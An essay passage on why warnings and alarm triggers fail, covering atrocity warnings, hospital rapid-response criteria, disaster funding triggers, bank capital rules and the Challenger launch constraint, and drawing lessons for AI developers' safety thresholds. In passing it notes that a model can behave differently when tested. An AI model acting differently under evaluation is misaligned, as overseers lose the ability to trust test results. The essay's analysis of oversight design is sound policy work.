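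The massacre in El Fasher, Sudan, followed unusually extensive warnings. Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab tracked the siege with satellite images. In August 2025, it reported that the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) had built more than 30 kilometres of earth walls around the city, which made it much harder for civilians to escape. The lab published its findings and shared them with American officials and members of the Security Council. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, publicly warned of ethnically driven atrocities if the city fell.

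In June 2024, the Security Council demanded that the RSF end the siege. In January 2025, the United States declared that the RSF had committed genocide and imposed sanctions on the group's leader and several companies. This time a finding of genocide came with a new response, but it was too weak to save the city.

Britain led the Security Council's work on Sudan. The Guardian reported in November 2025 that British officials had considered four plans for preventing atrocities there and chosen the least ambitious, citing limited resources. If so, the warning reached the right people and they believed it enough to draw up plans, so the weak step was their choice of plan.

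Sudan had also accused the United Arab Emirates of arming the RSF, which the Emirates deny. If the accusation is true, the Emirates had the kind of influence that the ICJ considered important in Serbia's case. But when the Emirates joined the Genocide Convention, they opted out of the article that lets the court hear such disputes, and in May 2025 the court dismissed Sudan's case for lack of jurisdiction. The Emirates still have a duty to prevent genocide, but Sudan can't enforce it in that court.

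### Which warnings persuade

In 1997, Alexander George and Jane Holl argued in a study for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict that better warnings don't necessarily make it easier to respond. A leader who accepts a warning has to decide what to do about it, and if all the options are unpleasant, doubting the warning is a way to avoid them. Even an uncertain warning gives leaders time to gather more information and prepare, which requires little of them, though George and Holl didn't think leaders should act forcefully on every vague alarm.

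*Warning about War*, by the political scientists Meyer, De Franco and Otto, examines what makes a warning persuasive. De Franco summarises the lessons of seven conflicts in *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues, 2022). Persuasive warnings are clear and specific, and they explain why the danger matters to the recipient. They usually come from someone the recipient knows and trusts, often an experienced official who knows whom to approach and when. Warnings are also more persuasive when they agree with what the recipient is hearing from journalists and other sources.

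Dallaire's cable was unusually specific, but it was weak on the other counts. He had been in his post for less than three months, New York already thought he was too eager, and the cable relied on one informant. This helps explain why such an alarming message had so little effect, though it doesn't excuse his superiors. De Franco also found that a warning can come too early, because leaders busy with existing crises put it aside. An organisation with a cautious legal culture may discourage its analysts from using the word "genocide" even when it would be the most effective word.

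An organisation can suppress its own warnings, as the UN did in the last months of Sri Lanka's civil war in 2009. UN staff collected evidence that thousands of civilians were dying, many of them from government shelling. Senior officials declined to publish the figures, partly because they considered them unverified and partly because they feared losing permission to deliver aid. An internal review led by Charles Petrie concluded in 2012 that the UN had failed, and described a "culture of trade-offs" in which staff kept quiet about abuses to preserve their access.

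The UN responded with a programme, Human Rights Up Front, meant to make staff speak up earlier. But in Myanmar, where the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya Muslims out of the country in 2017, UN officials again disagreed over whether to criticise the government publicly or work with it quietly. Gert Rosenthal, a former Guatemalan foreign minister, found in a 2019 review that they had never agreed on a common strategy, and he also blamed a lack of support from the Security Council. The UN had correctly diagnosed the problem after Sri Lanka, but its staff in Myanmar still needed the government's permission to work there.

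Psychology may make all of this worse. In an essay included by Zapata and colleagues, Paul Slovic describes three common reactions to mass suffering. People become numb as the number of victims grows, and they feel less inclined to help anyone when they can't help everyone. They also sincerely value distant lives but, when they have to choose, prioritize a goal that is easier to defend, such as national security. The third reaction fits the American memos of 1994 well.

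### What forecasts can do

Researchers have also tried to replace individual warnings with statistics. In 2003, Barbara Harff published a model based on 126 civil wars and regime collapses between 1955 and 1997. It correctly classified about three quarters of them by whether they led to genocide or political mass murder. Predicting future cases is harder, because the model was built from cases whose outcomes were already known.

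The Early Warning Project, run by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, ranks countries by their risk of a new mass killing within two years. In tests on past years, most countries where one began ranked in the top 30. But only a few new mass killings begin in any two-year period, so most of the top 30 will be false alarms, as is usual with rare dangers. A ranking like this is a good reason to send diplomats or collect more information, but not to send troops.

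The project counts a mass killing only if more than 1,000 people die within a year. Håvard Hegre, who helps run a rival forecasting system, criticises such cut-offs in the same collection as De Franco and Slovic. In 2020, a threshold of 1,000 deaths a year barely included the fighting in Ethiopia's Tigray region but excluded the wars in Mali and Burkina Faso, which were arguably no different in kind. A cut-off also hides how close a forecast came, because predictions of 900 deaths and 200 deaths both count only as "below 1,000". Hegre would rather forecast the number of deaths each month. Governments could still choose their own threshold for acting, and they could see when the numbers were approaching it.

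Clionadh Raleigh, who studies political violence, doubts that better forecasts will do much to prevent it, because she questions whether accurate and timely warnings lead to action. Rwanda and El Fasher support her view, at least for the last weeks before a massacre. Forecasts could still help earlier, when a response would be cheaper and governments would have fewer reasons to refuse.

### Whether acting would have worked

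A government could reasonably ignore a true warning if it had no way to help. The political scientist Alan Kuperman argues that this was largely true in Rwanda once the killing started. In his view, outsiders couldn't have recognised a nationwide genocide until about 20 April, and a large American force would then have needed weeks to arrive. He estimated that the force could have saved about 125,000 of the roughly 500,000 Tutsi he thinks died.

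The UN inquiry was much more optimistic, concluding that 2,500 peacekeepers should have been able to stop or at least limit the massacres, although it thought the actual force was too badly equipped and organised to do so. Kuperman is probably right that many people pictured a rescue as faster and easier than it would have been. But his estimate of 125,000 lives saved is hardly an argument for staying out. He also thought that a stronger force sent to Kigali months earlier could have deterred the killing or stopped it quickly. Dallaire had been asking for such a force, and sending it would have required the UN to act while the evidence was still uncertain.

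Even weak forces saved people. As the Security Council voted to reduce the mission, the State Department noted internally that peacekeepers were protecting 12,000 refugees in the capital. When Belgian peacekeepers abandoned a school where thousands had taken shelter, the militia waiting outside attacked those left behind. The French troops who arrived in June saved tens of thousands of Tutsi, according to Ferroggiaro, though they also let many of the genocide's planners escape.

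Macedonia is the usual example of prevention that worked. As war spread through the rest of Yugoslavia in 1992, Macedonia's president asked the UN for troops before any fighting began there. About 1,000 peacekeepers, including several hundred Americans, watched its borders until 1999, and the war didn't spread to Macedonia in those years. China then vetoed an extension of the mission, shortly after Macedonia recognised Taiwan. An armed rebellion broke out two years later, but diplomats helped end it within months.

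Nobody can prove that the peacekeepers prevented a war, because Macedonia might have stayed peaceful without them. The mission was also unusually easy to approve, since Macedonia's government wanted it and the troops were in little danger. But these conditions partly explain its success. The UN acted before anyone had to fight, so member states could respond to the warning with a commitment they were willing to make.

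### Bystanders and developers

AI companies are in a very different position from these governments. The United States would have had to risk its soldiers' lives to stop other people from killing, with no guarantee of success. A company warned about its own model only has to hold the model back. Kuperman's objection mostly doesn't apply, because the company can certainly prevent its own release, although a rival might still release something similar. The bystanders' record is therefore a poor guide to how often developers will keep their promises, and if anything is too pessimistic.

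In another way, developers are worse placed to act on warnings, because a company profits from the activity it would have to stop, whereas the United States had little to gain from the killing in Rwanda. The company also produces most of the evidence, interprets it and decides on the response. Dallaire, by contrast, was not responsible for the budget of the headquarters he warned. The closest equivalent to the bystander states is a government that learns of a danger at an AI company and has to decide whether to intervene. That government has an advantage over them, since the company is usually within its jurisdiction.

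The comparison with AI works best inside organisations. American officials hesitated to say "genocide" because people would then expect them to act, and Anthropic's old policy gave its staff a similar reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold. UN staff in Sri Lanka had figures they thought were too uncertain to publish, and evaluators with only a small study and an approaching launch face a similar judgement.

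UN headquarters' reading of Dallaire's mandate also resembles OpenAI's reading of its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. Both readings were defensible, but the UN inquiry's complaint applies to OpenAI too, since the company could have raised the ambiguity with its board before the launch.

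## Trials and field studies: alarm criteria in hospitals and disaster aid

Dallaire had to ask New York what his mandate allowed. Many hospitals try to spare their nurses from having to ask by setting numerical triggers that anyone on the ward can act on. Patients often have abnormal vital signs for hours before a cardiac arrest, so hospitals keep *rapid response teams*, usually intensive-care doctors and nurses, who come to the ward when a patient's pulse, breathing or blood pressure crosses a set limit. A hospital in Sydney introduced the first in 1989. These alarms go off every day, so researchers can test in trials whether staff act on them and whether that helps, which nobody can yet do for the thresholds in AI safety frameworks.

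### A trigger on every badge

*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports a trial that randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals, twelve to introduce a team and eleven to carry on as before. Staff in the twelve were to call the team if, for example, a patient's pulse fell below 40 or rose above 140, or their upper blood pressure reading dropped below 90. They could also call just because they were seriously worried. The twelve hospitals spent four months teaching staff the criteria, which they also put on posters and attached to every identity badge. The researchers then recorded outcomes for six months.

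Emergency calls were nearly three times as common in hospitals with the new teams, at 8.7 per 1,000 admissions against 3.1. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care hardly differed (5.31 per 1,000 against 5.86, well within chance). Staff had called the team for only 30 percent of the patients who met the criteria for a call and later went into intensive care.

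The teams may still be useful. *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult* (Chrysochoou and Gunn, 2006) points out that bad outcomes were rarer than the researchers had expected and varied more between hospitals, so the trial would have needed more than 100 hospitals to detect the improvement they were looking for. A later analysis of the same data, which the American patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet summarises in *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events* (2010), found fewer cardiac arrests where staff called early, though hospitals that call early may also be better in other ways.

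The 30 percent is the more useful number for anyone writing a trigger. These criteria were clear and numerical, everyone carried a copy, and the nurses had no commercial reason to ignore them. Most of the time the promised response still didn't happen, so vague wording and commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation when an AI company fails to act.

### Why staff didn't call

Staff miss some warnings before anyone has to decide how to respond. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019) reviewed 31 studies of how ward staff notice and report a patient's decline. In one, about 80 percent of patients had abnormal readings, but staff had documented the abnormality in only about a fifth of those cases. Automated monitoring did not solve the problem by itself. In another study, staff failed to call for help for 81 percent of patients with automated monitoring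 and 53 percent of those without it, perhaps because the machines recorded more abnormalities for staff to overlook.

When staff did see the signs, they often thought they could cope. In one of Difonzo's studies, staff who hadn't called the team said in 52 percent of cases that they believed the situation was under control. Hierarchy also mattered. Three quarters of the nurses in a Canadian survey would tell the responsible doctor before calling the team, and 15 percent feared criticism. In a study that compared doctors and nurses, 29 percent of doctors' calls came late, compared with 18 percent of nurses' calls.

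The criteria were supposed to make this confidence irrelevant. Marshall, Kitto and colleagues (2011), in *Why don't hospital staff activate the rapid response system (RRS)?*, explain that fixed limits let a nurse ask for help without first working out what is wrong. But if the team that arrives criticises the caller, a whole ward can learn to hesitate next time. Nurses interviewed for *We Don’t Want to Cry Wolf* didn't always know whether others would accept their reason for calling, even though the criteria already defined what counted as a valid reason.

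So a trigger can fail without anyone granting a waiver or reinterpreting its wording, because staff decide case by case that a patient is an exception. *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score* describes one hospital's review of serious events, which found that staff had followed the whole protocol in only 12 of 144 cases. That figure exaggerates the problem, since it leaves out patients who recovered because somebody followed the rules. Across the studies Difonzo reviewed, staff called late or not at all for between 21 and 57 percent of patients who met the criteria.

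Practice seems to help. Five years after one hospital introduced its team, the share of late calls had fallen from 40 percent to 22 percent. By then the staff had used the trigger many times. No AI company has yet had that much practice with its own trigger.

### Taking the call out of the ward's hands

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, redesigned the step that had failed in Australia. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes software that calculates, every hour, each ward patient's risk of deteriorating within the next 12 hours. If the risk reaches 8 percent, an alert goes to specially trained nurses who work remotely. Ward staff don't see it. The remote nurses check the patient's records and contact a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who has no regular patients. That nurse assesses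 the patient and contacts the doctor. The remote nurses keep following the case to make sure staff stick to the procedure.

Kaiser removed the need for anyone on the ward to decide, case by case, whether to raise the alarm. The doctor still decides on treatment, which may mean intensive care or a talk about palliative care.

Kaiser introduced the system in 19 hospitals at different times, so Escobar and colleagues could compare patients who set off an alert with patients who would have set one off at hospitals that didn't have the system yet. Within 30 days, 15.8 percent of patients with the system and 20.4 percent of those without it had died. After adjusting for age, illness and other differences, the researchers estimated that the risk of death was 16 percent lower with the system, or roughly 520 fewer deaths a year (plausible range 209 to 831).

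The Kaiser study is the best hospital evidence for taking the decision to call for help away from staff at the bedside, but it wasn't a randomised trial. Logistics determined the order in which most of the hospitals joined. The researchers found no consistent change in treatment that would explain the lower death rate, and they couldn't rule out that Kaiser's hospitals had become more attentive overall.

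The alert threshold is low. A patient exactly at the threshold has an 8 percent chance of deteriorating in the next 12 hours. Kaiser can tolerate the many false alarms because the first response is a nurse reading a chart. Even with this low threshold, the alerts catch only about half the patients who deteriorate.

### Trials that point the other way

Automatic alerts have also failed. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, Kollef and colleagues sent alerts for some patients straight to the response team and withheld them for others. About 18 percent of patients in each group went to intensive care, and Escobar and colleagues note that deaths didn't fall, although patients in the alert group went home sooner. The trial was small, with 571 patients, but it suggests that alerting the right people may not be enough. At another American hospital, an automated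 score went to the ward's own nurses, who largely ignored it.

A trial of CONCERN complicates the case for compulsory follow-up. The system infers how worried nurses are from how often they check on a patient and what they write down. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 hospital units. In half of them, the patient's record showed a green, yellow or red icon to every nurse and doctor on the team. The hospitals didn't change their rules for responding, and nobody had to act on a red icon. The risk of death was 36 percent lower in the units with the icon. NEJM Journal Watch gives death rates of 0.55 percent with the icon and 0.95 percent without it.

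Unexpected transfers to intensive care rose by a quarter, so staff evidently acted. One plausible explanation is that the icon bypassed the hierarchy, because a nurse no longer had to persuade a doctor to take a worry seriously once the whole team could see it. If so, making a warning visible to many people can sometimes take the place of a rule. This fits the earlier calculation for AI companies, in which a higher chance of exposure mattered far more than a bigger fine.

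But people can also acknowledge an alert and do little about it. Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* summarises a trial in five Saudi hospitals that attached a list of recommended steps to each sepsis alert. Nurses and doctors acknowledged nearly three quarters of the alerts. Yet within 12 hours only 14 percent of the patients concerned had a lactate test, one of the recommended steps, compared with 10 percent of similar patients whose alerts were hidden from staff. An AI developer that counts how many executives have read a risk report could likewise overlook whether they acted on it.

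The Saudi trial's results on deaths are also hard to interpret. Death was 15 percent less likely with the alerts after adjustment for changes over time, but the raw rates were almost identical (3.2 and 3.1 percent), and the trial ran through the pandemic. Responding to a false alarm can also do harm. Patients in the alert group had more *C. difficile* infections, which antibiotics can bring on, and more of them needed dialysis or similar treatment.

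The newest reviews leave it unclear whether these systems reduce deaths. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, found 21 percent lower odds of dying in hospital where staff used Britain's standard score, but most of the studies only compared a hospital before and after it adopted the score. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, included only randomised trials and found no clear effect on deaths from any kind of electronic monitoring. Their main analysis of deaths used 13,716 observations, less than a quarter of the number in CONCERN alone, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Yin, Li and colleagues suggest that results may depend on the response pathway as well as the algorithm.

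Hospital studies have shown fairly convincingly that people fail to act on clear alarm criteria when raising the alarm is left to them. It is less certain whether raising the alarm automatically saves lives. That probably depends on whether the responders have time to act and something useful to do.

### Waiting for the word "famine"

Responding to a disaster warning costs far more than visiting a hospital bedside, and the people who receive the warning usually have to fund the response. Forecasters began warning of drought in the Horn of Africa in August 2010. By March 2011, FEWS NET, a famine-forecasting network funded by the US government, was warning of possible famine in parts of southern Somalia if the next rains failed. The rains failed, but donors gave little until the UN declared famine in two regions on 20 July. Money then arrived quickly. A study for FEWS NET and the UN's food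 agency later estimated that the crisis killed about 258,000 people, around half of them children under five.

The famine declaration was a poor trigger because it could come only after many people had died. The scale that aid agencies use requires, among other things, at least two deaths per 10,000 people per day, or 100 deaths a day in a region of 500,000. The forecasts had arrived early enough, but donors had no agreement to pay when a forecast reached a certain level, so each government decided afresh and most waited for proof.

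Donors had other reasons to wait. The Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled much of southern Somalia and had expelled many aid agencies, and American officials worried that aid would end up in the group's hands. Rob Bailey of the think tank Chatham House also argued that political incentives favour delay. A minister who pays early may have to defend spending on a famine that never came, and gets little credit if the aid prevents one.

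A fresh decision doesn't always come late, though. When drought returned in 2017, donors acted on the warnings months earlier, and Somalia avoided another famine declaration. The memory of 2011 probably helped, as did better access to the people at risk. But donors could have refused again, and someone had to persuade them while the drought got worse.

### Paying on a forecast

Before the 2020 monsoon in Bangladesh, the UN's emergency fund and several aid agencies agreed on who would get help if the Jamuna River threatened to flood, what help they would get, and which forecasts would trigger the funding. One trigger required a forecast about ten days ahead to show a better-than-even chance of severe flooding, and another required a forecast about five days ahead to confirm the danger. The fund had already collected the money from donors. When the forecast met the trigger in July, the fund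 released $5.2 million in about four hours.

The World Food Programme used part of this to send roughly $53 each to more than 23,000 households, mostly before the water peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues compared them with similar households that had been on the list but missed the payment for administrative reasons. Households that received the cash were 36 percent less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were still eating better, and they had lost fewer possessions.

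That comparison is between cash and no cash, so it can't show how much the timing contributed. A later trial by the International Rescue Committee in north-east Nigeria gave some farming households money before expected floods and others the same amount afterwards. The households that got the money early did more to prepare. This is better evidence for acting on a forecast, but it covers one place and one season, and it doesn't show how well the system works when the flood doesn't come. After a false alarm, a poor family still has $53 it can use, so much less is wasted than if the money had been spent on evacuating a city.

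### A trigger that held and still failed

The World Bank's pandemic bonds also removed the need for a new decision. In 2017, investors bought $320 million of bonds and received high interest, which donor governments helped to pay. If an outbreak met the bonds' conditions, some or all of the investors' money would go to poor countries. An outside modelling firm calculated whether the conditions had been met, so neither the Bank nor the investors could decide that an outbreak didn't count.

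But the conditions were complicated. They covered the number of deaths, the spread across borders and the rate of growth, and required at least twelve weeks to pass after the outbreak began. The bonds paid nothing for an Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people, because too few died in a second country. A separate cash fund did pay out. COVID-19 met the conditions only on 31 March 2020, two months after the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency. The payout, including some related insurance contracts, came to about $196 million for 64 countries, or roughly $3 million each.

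The investors kept their commitment and paid once the conditions were met, but the payout was late and small for a pandemic response. The delay was deliberate. Investors did not want to pay for outbreaks that would fizzle out, and every extra condition made the bonds cheaper for the donors. Removing discretion helps only if the trigger is set at the right point, and nobody can correct a fixed trigger in time. A company that ties its AI threshold to proof of actual harm would have the same problem, even if it kept its word.

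| System | Who reads the signal | Who decides | Who pays | Is a fresh decision needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian hospital teams | Ward staff | Ward staff call, the team treats | The hospital | Not under the rules, but staff made one anyway |
| Kaiser Permanente | Software, then remote nurses | The doctor chooses the treatment | Kaiser | Only about treatment |
| Somalia, 2011 | Famine forecasters | Each donor government | The same governments | Yes |
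| Bangladesh, 2020 | Flood forecasters | The UN and aid agencies, before the season | A fund that already held the money | No |
| Pandemic bonds | An outside modelling firm | The contract's authors, in 2017 | Investors who had already handed over the money | No, for the payout |

### What carries over to AI

The biggest difference between hospital alarms and AI danger thresholds is how often they are triggered. At Kaiser's threshold, the software produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients, so a hospital with 350 ward patients would see about 3,650 a year. Kaiser built its model from nearly 650,000 hospital stays, of which about 19,000 involved a deterioration. If the threshold is wrong, the hospital can tell from its records within months. An AI developer may reach one serious threshold in a year, and by the next one both the models and the framework will have changed. A handful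 of cases is too few to calculate how often OpenAI's Critical threshold gives a false alarm, and OpenAI can't run a trial that applies the threshold to only half its models.

Developers could still build the kind of record that hospitals have for some of their smaller triggers, which fire often, such as the monitoring alerts to which OpenAI's staff must respond within 30 minutes. For rare triggers, they could run drills. Heron's developer might give its evaluators realistic invented results, without telling the managers in advance, and time how long anyone takes to declare the trigger met. A drill can't reproduce the pressure of a real launch, but it could reveal that two departments each expect the other to make the declaration.

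The consequences of a false alarm differ too. A mistaken call to a rapid response team wastes some of the team's time, while a mistaken delay to a launch is very expensive. Kaiser's arrangement suggests splitting the response into two stages. A worrying score could automatically send Heron's results to outside reviewers, with staff whose only job is to chase the case until it is closed. These steps would take so little time and money that many false alarms would be acceptable. The decision whether to delay the launch would come later, on better evidence, and the people with a launch date to meet could not stop the review from starting.

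The way Bangladesh's scheme handled money is harder to copy. The fund already had the cash, and investors in the pandemic bonds had handed theirs over years before. A company can't set aside a delay in advance, but it can make one less disruptive by leaving spare weeks in the schedule and not promising customers a date before the tests are finished. It could also give an outsider control of the release, which is closer to what the bondholders accepted. Bank regulators have tried related ideas with capital triggers.

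Finally, measuring a river doesn't change how fast it rises, and the families on the Jamuna don't run the flood gauge. AI developers have neither advantage, because a model can behave differently when it is being tested and the developers run the tests themselves. If a developer made its response automatic but kept control of the measurement, people who would once have pressed it not to respond would instead press for a score that didn't trigger the response.

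## Institutional records: bank capital rules and the Challenger launch

American banks calculate the figures that determine whether regulators must close them, so their managers face much the same temptation as an AI developer that runs its own tests. The most important figure is a bank's *capital*, roughly what it owns minus what it owes. Capital absorbs losses before depositors, or the government fund that insures them, lose anything. Since 1991, US law has required regulators to take set steps as a bank's capital falls. Congress passed that law after a decade in which regulators could wait and often did.

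### Insolvent but open

Savings and loan institutions, or thrifts, took deposits and lent the money as long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates soared around 1980, they had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. By the end of 1982 more than 400 thrifts were insolvent, but regulators let most of them stay open, a practice called *regulatory forbearance*. The regulators also cut the minimum capital requirement from 5 percent to 3 percent and accepted looser accounting, so a thrift could get weaker and still comply.

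The regulators had reasons to wait. The insurance fund couldn't afford to pay off the depositors of every insolvent thrift, and lower interest rates might have saved some thrifts. But the owners of an insolvent thrift have nothing left to lose, which gives them an incentive to gamble. Suppose a thrift owes $20 million more than its assets are worth and makes a bet with a 25% chance of gaining $40 million and a 75% chance of losing $40 million. The owners come out $20 million ahead if they win and are no worse off if they lose, but the insurance fund's expected loss rises from $20 million to $45 million.

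*Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* compares states that had more forbearance with states that had less. To separate the effects of forbearance from those of local conditions in the 1980s, the study uses the spread of a particular bank charter in the 1800s, which influenced how much forbearance each state later got. States with more forbearance had more lending and property activity at first, then deeper falls once it ended in 1989. The estimates imply that a stricter policy could have avoided the recession of 1990–91. That is a lot to infer from one historical accident, but if insolvent thrifts were gambling, one would expect a boom followed by a bust.

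Officials who strictly enforced the rules by closing a thrift could also face immediate anger from its owners and politicians, while the losses from waiting came later and fell on taxpayers. In 1987, five US senators met regulators to discuss complaints from Lincoln Savings, a California thrift. Examiners in San Francisco then recommended seizing it, but officials in Washington took the case away from them, and Lincoln stayed open until 1989. Its failure cost the government more than $3 billion.

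### Capital levels that compel a response

The 1991 law introduced *prompt corrective action*, which sorts banks into five categories. The U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action* defines the upper categories relative to a required minimum, and regulators set the numbers. The main levels today are listed below. *Risk-weighted* assets count safe assets, such as government bonds, for less than risky loans.

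| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Capital as a share of all assets | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 10% | At least 5% | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% | At least 4% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank submits a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days, and faces limits on growth and dividends |
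| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Regulators impose further measures, such as a forced sale of shares, a merger or new managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | No separate level | 2% or less, on a narrower measure of capital | Regulators take control of the bank within 90 days, usually to close it |

Congress let regulators avoid closing a critically undercapitalised bank but made it awkward to do so. A regulator can take a different action only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agrees that it would work better than closure. The regulator must document its reasons and decide again every 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised, on average, during the quarter that begins 270 days after it became so, the regulator must close it. The main exception requires the head of the regulator and the chair of the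 FDIC both to certify that the bank is viable. When a failure causes the fund a large loss, an inspector general must report on what went wrong.

Congress also recognised that a capital trigger depends on the bank's accounts being accurate. A companion provision, the U.S. Code's *Accounting objectives, standards, and requirements*, calls for accounting that will "accurately reflect the capital" of banks and so help regulators act promptly.

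The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first severe test of prompt corrective action. CLMR's *Government Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework* explains that Congress then ordered a review by its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The GAO reported in 2011 that every bank that had gone through the process because of low capital and then failed had cost the insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' size, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had never gone through it. An earlier GAO review, in 2007, had found that regulators generally took the required steps. The problem was that capital tends to fall late, after loans have gone bad and the bank has admitted it.

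Suppose a bank has $1 billion of assets and $40 million of capital, or 4 percent. Borrowers stop repaying $60 million of its loans, and the bank will eventually recover half of that. Once it recognises the $30 million loss, its capital falls to about 1 percent of its assets and the 90-day deadline starts. Until then the ratio stays at 4 percent, and the bank's managers have considerable discretion over when to recognise the loss. During the crisis, regulators were less likely to intervene in banks that were slow to recognise losses, and some evidence suggests that regulators used the unclear accounts as a reason to wait.

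Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, estimated what the delays cost. They studied 433 commercial banks that regulators closed between 2007 and 2014 to determine when each would have closed under a stricter standard. According to Florida Atlantic University, the banks fell below Cole and White's proposed 2 percent thresholds an average of 12 to 18 months before they closed. Closing them at that point could have saved as much as $18.5 billion, or 37 percent, of the FDIC's estimated $49.8 billion in costs. But the estimate covers only banks that eventually closed, so it omits the cost of closing any that fell below the thresholds and would have recovered.

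The fastest closure isn't always the best. *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution* models a regulator who watches depositors withdraw uninsured money after bad news and must decide when to intervene. In the model, fast intervention can't both minimise public losses and be the best policy overall. This is a reason to choose the timing carefully, but it doesn't justify leaving the choice to an official whom the bank's owners can pressure.

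### An evaded trigger and a blind one

IndyMac, a large California thrift, was about to fall just below the well-capitalised level for the quarter that ended in March 2008. A regional director at its regulator let it count $18 million that its parent company contributed in May as if the money had arrived in March. This let IndyMac keep taking deposits through brokers without asking permission. It failed in July and cost the insurance fund more than $10 billion. An inspector general exposed the backdating that December, and the director, who had helped overrule the examiners at Lincoln two decades earlier, lost the post.

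The capital trigger failed at Silicon Valley Bank without anyone evading it, because it was based on the wrong measure. The bank served technology start-ups and had put much of their deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. At the end of that year, its parent company had about $16 billion of equity and about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds that it planned to hold until they matured. The capital rules did not count those losses, so the bank still qualified as well capitalised.

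Ignoring unrealised losses on bonds is reasonable if a bank can wait for the bonds to pay out in full. Silicon Valley Bank could not count on waiting, because more than 90 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit and its customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew $42 billion, and they were trying to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, when regulators closed the bank. It was still well capitalised on its last reported figures. Even if the trigger had fired that week, a 90-day deadline would have been too long to help, because the run took two days.

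Supervisors had noticed some of the danger at Silicon Valley Bank, which had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its staff hadn't made the bank fix its problems quickly enough. The findings didn't trigger a set response, so supervisors had to use their discretion, which did no better than the capital trigger. In 2011, the GAO had included a trigger based on something other than capital among its options for improving the law, and it took the idea to Congress again after the bank failed. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Verner, 2026) lists some complaints that supervisors delay closures and others that they restrict credit too much.

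Evasion and poor measurement need different remedies. Taking the decision away from the regional director would have stopped the backdating at IndyMac, but it would not have helped at Silicon Valley Bank, whose reported capital was above the required level. Similarly, Heron's developer could let an incorruptible outsider make the declaration and still release a dangerous model if the outsider's only evidence was a virology quiz.

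### The launch constraint

The space shuttle took off with two booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol built in segments. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, to seal it against burning gas. In June 1985, engineers took apart a booster from an April flight and found that the primary ring in its nozzle joint had never sealed. Gas had burned away 0.171 inches of the ring, almost twice what NASA's analysis had treated as the maximum, and had also damaged the backup.

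Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded by imposing a *launch constraint*. Under a 1980 NASA memo, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it "will not occur on the flight vehicle", which is a stricter standard than most if-then commitments set.

Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row, according to the 1986 Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. When the commission asked what a constraint meant, Mulloy answered that managers had to "address the observations" at the review before each flight. Managers had reinterpreted a rule against launching as a requirement to present data, which they used to argue that any damage was within past experience and that the earlier reasons for accepting it still held.

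The seventh flight was Challenger's, and it had no recorded waiver. In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to help close problems that had been open for six months or more. Thiokol proposed closing the joint problem, although its engineers were still looking for a fix. When the commission asked Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the proposal, why he had done so, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy testified that the listing was a clerical error, and that because of it nobody flagged the constraint in the reviews for Challenger's flight.

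The constraint also applied to the wrong joint. It covered the nozzle joint, but Challenger failed at a *field joint*, one of those that workers assembled at the launch site. The Presidential Commission heard at its last hearing that the problem report for field joints listed "none" under launch constraints. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out to Mulloy that the damage had discredited the analysis of the nozzle joint, so the similar analysis of the field joint should have been suspect too. Strictly obeying the constraint would have kept the shuttle on the ground in 1985, but possibly only until NASA was satisfied with the nozzle joint.

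Few people were in a position to object. NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but officials at that level apparently didn't know about this one. A handwritten note on the problem report read "constraint can be lifted by project manager". Mulloy had imposed the constraint, decided what it meant and waived it, and he was also responsible for having the boosters ready to fly.

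### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning, which alarmed Thiokol's engineers. The coldest previous launch, with the joints at 53°F, had left jet-black soot behind the primary O-rings of two field joints. In laboratory tests, a compressed O-ring at 100°F kept contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't recovered after ten minutes. The seal on a real booster had to work within a fraction of a second.

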